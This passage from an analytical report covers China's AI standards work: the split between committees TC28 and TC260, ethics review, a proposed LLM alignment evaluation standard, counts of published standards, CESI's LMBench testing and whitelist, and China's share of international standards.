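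The seven titles without the prefix are mostly about how an organisation manages AI. They cover general rules for trustworthiness, trustworthy datasets, and federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. Two more cover risk management, one on assessing how well an organisation does it and the other on guidelines for generative AI systems.

This broadly fits CESI's division of labour between TC28 and TC260, but the boundary between them is unclear. The guidelines on generative AI risks lack TC260's prefix, even though generative AI security is TC260's subject. TC260 has also proposed a test of how mature an organisation's AI security is, which could cover much the same practices as the risk management assessment, so companies might have to prepare for both.

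### Who is responsible for ethics

The only ethics title among the 21 is Part 2, on AI, of a proposed standard on the management system for science and technology ethics committees. CESI does not name the committee that would write it. "Part 2" suggests a series on ethics committees in general, so the standard might come from outside both TC28 and TC260.

The proposal has a clear purpose. China's draft rules on ethics review would apply to AI work that may endanger health, human dignity, the environment or public order, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*. An organisation that sets up a review committee under such rules would need to know how to run it. CESI has also published a research report on these reviews, with eight points for reviewers to assess:

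- protection of human rights
- sustainable development
- cultural diversity
- privacy
- fairness and justice
- system security
- transparency of algorithms
- supervision and accountability

These are closer to the concerns of the 2018 white paper than anything in the 2020 guidelines. But a research report is not binding, and none of the 21 titles mentions fairness or explainability, which the ministries had asked for a year earlier. The general rules on trustworthiness may cover both. CESI put two international documents on ethical and societal concerns at the end of its list, which committees could adapt instead of writing their own from scratch.

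Progress has been slow despite early interest. CESI's working group on social ethics was due to deliver a paper soon after the 2018 white paper. The General Group has since published ethics reports, but these can only guide the committees that write standards.

TC260 also issued guidance on the ethical risks of AI in 2021 and published its *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* in May 2026 (TC260, 2026). The first of the guidelines' nine principles is human well-being, much as it was in CESI's white paper eight years earlier. Under the guidelines, developers should keep systems under human control, service providers should let users opt out, and both should pay particular attention to vulnerable groups. The guidelines are a reference for companies and regulators, not a national standard, but they show that TC260 still considers ethics part of its remit, even though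 the 2024 guidelines put ethics under governance.

### The alignment evaluation standard

The list of 21 omits one relevant project, "Large Language Model Alignment Capability Evaluation". CESI put it among the benchmarks for general large models, with standards on multimodal models and code generation. Its project number, 20252039-Z-469, marks it as a guiding technical document.

In AI research, alignment usually means making a model act as its developers, its users or society would want. CESI does not define the term in its slides or specify what the standard would measure. But the security benchmark in CESI's own scheme for testing models has three parts: legal compliance, "value alignment" and privacy protection. The standard may therefore test whether a model's answers reflect approved values. ANSI notes that Chinese AI rules stress "core socialist values", and testing for those would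 differ greatly from testing whether a model follows its user's instructions or deceives its developers.

TC28 is more likely to be the author, because the standard is catalogued under large models, which are TC28's subject, and its title lacks TC260's prefix. If the final text includes ways to measure values, though, it will overlap with TC260's work on the security of generative AI services.

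## What was published, tested and taken abroad by the end of 2025

By July 2025, China had published 27 national AI standards and 25 sector standards, and was developing another 20 national and 127 sector standards. These figures come from the General Group's work report, as summarised by SESEC, and are the best measure of output because they separate published standards from those still in development. Other counts from the same month are much higher.

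### Why the counts differ

The white papers' totals, about 200 standards in 2018 and 215 in 2021, are a poor guide to what China had finished because CESI listed drafts and proposals alongside published standards. The lists also included many standards on robots, biometrics and smart cities. Ding and colleagues noted that ISO and IEC, the parent bodies of the international SC 42, were adopting 20 of the 200, but 19 of those covered biometrics and one covered robots.

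Later counts are narrower. SESEC's *The Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the 2023 figures below, and SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) gives those for December 2025.

| Date | Who counted | Published | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | China's SC 42 | 5 national | 11 national in development |
| July 2025 | General Group | 27 national, 25 sector | 20 national and 127 sector in development, 3 and 45 in pre-research |
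| July 2025 | Working groups of China's SC 42 | 43 | 87 |
| July 2025 | Speech at the SC 42 plenary | 83 national, 53 sector | Not given |
| December 2025 | China's SC 42 and the General Group | 136 national and 208 sector, published or not | Included in the total |

China's SC 42 reported more published standards than the 27 national ones the General Group counted, apparently because SC 42's working groups counted everything they had worked on. The chips group alone listed five national standards, four group standards and one international standard, according to SESEC. The General Group left out group and international standards, but it should have included national standards from other committees, such as TC260.

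The figure of 83 "published" national standards is probably a mistake. SESEC's December report gives 83 as the total number of national standards that the two bodies had identified by July, finished or not. Even then the figures don't quite match, since the General Group's counts for its three stages add up to only 50. Guiding technical documents may make up the other 33, as CESI's July slides list more than 20 of them.

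Most of the unfinished work is on sector standards, partly because of a SAC rule. SESEC reported in 2023 that if SAC thinks a standard is mainly about using AI in an industry, committees can propose it only as a sector standard.

### Progress towards the 2026 targets

The 2024 guidelines set a target of more than 50 new national and sector standards by 2026. The General Group's two published totals add up to 52, but some of these standards predate the guidelines. Subtracting the five national standards of December 2023 leaves 47. This figure is rough because the 2023 count covered only China's SC 42 and some of the 47 may date from early 2024.

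More standards followed in the second half of 2025, including one on AI risk management in October. At the end of December, 88 of MIIT/TC1's standards had passed working-group review, 52 were pending ministry approval, 22 were awaiting final approval and 18 were still under research, according to SESEC. These figures may overlap, and none includes published standards. If MIIT approves the 52, MIIT/TC1 will have met the target by itself. China had probably met it, or come very close, by the end of 2025.

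That is modest next to China's total output. China issued 4,929 national standards of all kinds in 2025, 56% more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *China's issuance of national standards up 56 pct in 2025* (2026).

Some of the AI standards are easy to count twice because sources date them differently. SESEC's December report dates the three national standards on large models, the GB/T 45288 series, to 29 December 2025. But the cover of Part 2, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation, gives 28 February 2025 as the date of both publication and entry into force, and by July CESI had already listed all three as published.

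Publication continued in 2026, mostly as guiding technical documents, the least binding form. On 30 April the State Administration for Market Regulation approved 16 of these, starting with a series that grades how intelligent phones, televisions and other devices are. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026) reports that eight such documents on connecting AI agents to one another also came out that year. The two groups may overlap, and it is unclear whether guiding documents count towards the target. Experts at the December meeting thought both series might later become recommended or even mandatory standards.

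Progress on the second target, more than 1,000 companies promoting or applying standards, is harder to judge. SESEC's December report repeats the targets for new and international standards but gives no figure for companies. Hundreds of companies have joined China's SC 42, which shows that they are interested in writing standards but not that they use them.

### LMBench and the whitelist

In its July 2025 slides, CESI described a process that starts with research and a standard. Evaluators then test products against the standard, the results form a directory, and buyers use it to find suppliers. A recommended standard can therefore affect sales.

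CESI assessed large models while the national standard for testing them was still a draft. In late 2023, models from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and 360 passed its "large model standard compliance assessment", which was meant to produce a compliance directory, according to The Decoder's *China releases first four politically approved language models*.

CESI's current test suite, LMBench, has a general benchmark for language and multimodal models, a security benchmark, and separate benchmarks for eight fields, including finance, education, steel and electric power. Evaluators measure how well a model understands and generates content, how fast it runs, and how mature the service around it is. They combine objective tests with comparisons between models, manual grading and expert review. Part 2 of GB/T 45288 sets the metrics for understanding and generation. Siemens was the only foreign company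 that helped develop Parts 1 and 2.

By July 2025 CESI had evaluated language models from ten organisations, of which it named five: Alibaba, Inspur, Baidu, Zhipu and China Mobile. The evaluations produced a general "whitelist" of models for state-owned enterprises. CESI was also helping Sinopec, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid choose base models for their own systems.

By December, the programme's evaluators had completed more than 1,000 test tasks for nearly 30 vendors and called the models over 950,000 times, the State Administration for Market Regulation told Science and Technology Daily. They had also tried out Huawei's Pangu, iFlytek's Spark and China Mobile's Jiutian in practical settings.

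The whitelist is the best evidence that companies use the standards, because a vendor that wants to sell to Sinopec has a commercial reason to be on it. But the figures come from the institute that runs the tests and the agency that publishes the standards. They measure testing, and a vendor may take a test without changing its model. Neither source gives figures for how many models failed or how many contracts depended on the list.

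CESI has a similar tool for hardware, AISBench, which measures the performance of AI servers with different combinations of chips, frameworks and operating systems. Huawei, Inspur, Sugon and the American chipmaker NVIDIA helped draft the standards it is based on.

### Maturity assessments

Other assessments grade the organisation that uses or supplies AI. CESI's Artificial Intelligence Management Capability Maturity Model (AIMM) has five levels. At level 1 a company manages AI project by project, without a clear strategy. At level 3 it has management systems for the whole organisation, and at level 5 its methods can serve as an example to others. Each level also requires a certain grade under an older national standard for data management, so a company that wants a high AI grade may need a data assessment too.

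AIMM began as a group standard in January 2025 and became a national project in October, with Huawei and Alibaba Cloud among the companies leading it. The national standard was still unpublished at the end of the year.

The national standard on AI risk management, GB/T 46347-2025, is further along. It scores an organisation on six abilities: planning, communication, assessment, treatment, monitoring and review. CESI has announced pilot assessments in software, internet services, finance and the defence industry, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). SESEC expects state-affiliated and large private companies to start asking their suppliers for these assessments, because voluntary standards in China have often become practical conditions of market access in this way. The pilots are too recent to test this forecast.

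### One institute as drafter and tester

CESI runs the secretariat of China's SC 42, drafts standards, builds the tools that test products against them, and advises buyers on the results. It also drafts standards for other committees, and TC260 lists it first among the organisations that drafted the security requirements for generative AI services.

This creates two possible conflicts of interest. An institute that runs tests has a reason to write standards that require testing, and to prefer requirements that its own tools already measure. It also depends on the companies it tests, since Alibaba, Huawei and others supply many of the experts who write the drafts. CESI's diagram of the chain from standard to market includes "revenue sharing" but does not make clear who would receive the money, and the slides give no prices for the tests.

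Two practical arguments support the arrangement: the people who wrote a metric know best how to apply it, and trial runs can expose a bad metric before SAC publishes it. SESEC reported in September 2024 that China's SC 42 had tested and validated its evaluation standard for large models before the final technical review. CAICT similarly used MIIT/TC1's standard on embodied intelligence for a first round of tests, which six companies completed before the standard was published.

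CESI does not address the conflict in its slides, which carry a motto that includes "Impartiality". The nearest thing to an answer is that, according to the market regulator, the China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment has recognised the testing capability behind LMBench. This should reassure buyers that the evaluators can run the tests properly, but it doesn't settle whether the standard sets the right requirements, or whether the institute that wrote it should also compile the whitelist. None of this is evidence that CESI has favoured any company, but without published scores outsiders would find it hard to check whether it has.

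### The Beijing meeting of 2018

The international subcommittee SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, with 19 countries as full members. CESI coordinated the large Chinese delegation, and CESI vice president Sun Wenlong led it. The delegation presented the new white paper and proposed work on neural network representation, model compression and knowledge graphs.

Ding and colleagues reported that ANSI, the American standards body, won a fierce contest for the secretariat. They called it a consolation "of sorts" for China that Beijing was chosen as host and Wael Diab, a senior director at Huawei, as chair. Liu Yuli of CESI became convener of the study group on computational approaches, which Chinese media presented as a gain in the country's "right to speak" on AI.

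Ding and colleagues thought that China's strong start could give it influence over many issues, including ethical and social norms, because the committee was likely to take up subjects such as algorithmic bias.

### China's share of international standards

CESI's figures from July 2025 show a much smaller role in the international SC 42 than that:

| | Standards led | Registered experts | Posts |
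|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 31 | Over 300 | Conveners for trustworthiness and for language processing |
| China | 9 | Over 100 | Convener for computational approaches |
| United States | 8 | Over 400 | Chair and committee manager |

China led nine of the 81 standards, or about 11%. Its share had been 12% in December 2023, so it barely changed as the committee grew. The 81 must include unfinished work, since three of China's nine were still in development. Diab said at a plenary in India that 35 standards had been published, according to Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership*.

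Diab was still chair at that meeting, but CESI counts the post as American. A Huawei executive's election in 2018 is therefore weak evidence of China's influence in 2025. The number of experts can also be a poor measure of that influence. In December 2023 the secretariat of China's SC 42 planned to remove 42 of its 85 registered experts for inactivity.

By December 2025 China had led six published standards and was leading five more. Most are technical, on subjects such as data quality, knowledge engineering and the performance of classifiers. The two closest to the social questions that Ding and colleagues had in mind are a published specification on keeping automated AI systems controllable and a draft on the risks of generative AI. Leading projects is an incomplete measure of influence, because members can also change a text through comments and votes, but this record offers little support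 for the idea that China would set the committee's ethical agenda.

CESI counted 100 standards in the AI for multimedia group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. China led 96 of them, South Korea three and Brazil one. The standards cover subjects such as AI cloud platforms, agents and home broadband gateways. CESI's list of the group's main participants includes neither the United States nor any European country, so China's share partly reflects a lack of competition. According to ISS, Serbia's standards institute, a senior ITU official put the whole agency's published AI standards at about 70, so CESI's 100 probably includes drafts or standards only loosely about AI.

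With work on this scale, China has very likely met its target of taking part in at least 20 international standards by 2026.

China has adopted international standards more slowly than it has taken its own abroad. In 2023 SAC told China's SC 42 to convert, in principle, every suitable standard from the international committee into a national one. By July 2025 the responsible working group had adopted two key standards, on terminology and on management systems.

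The draft on generative AI risks suggests why. China leads the international version, and its drafters at Alibaba Cloud are also writing a national standard on the same subject. They borrowed the international draft's framework but expect to change the technical content too much for the national standard to count as an adoption. Many Chinese experts at the December meeting wanted to publish the national version first. Four months later, participants at a symposium CESI convened in Beijing named poor alignment with international standards as a problem for Chinese AI companies expanding abroad.
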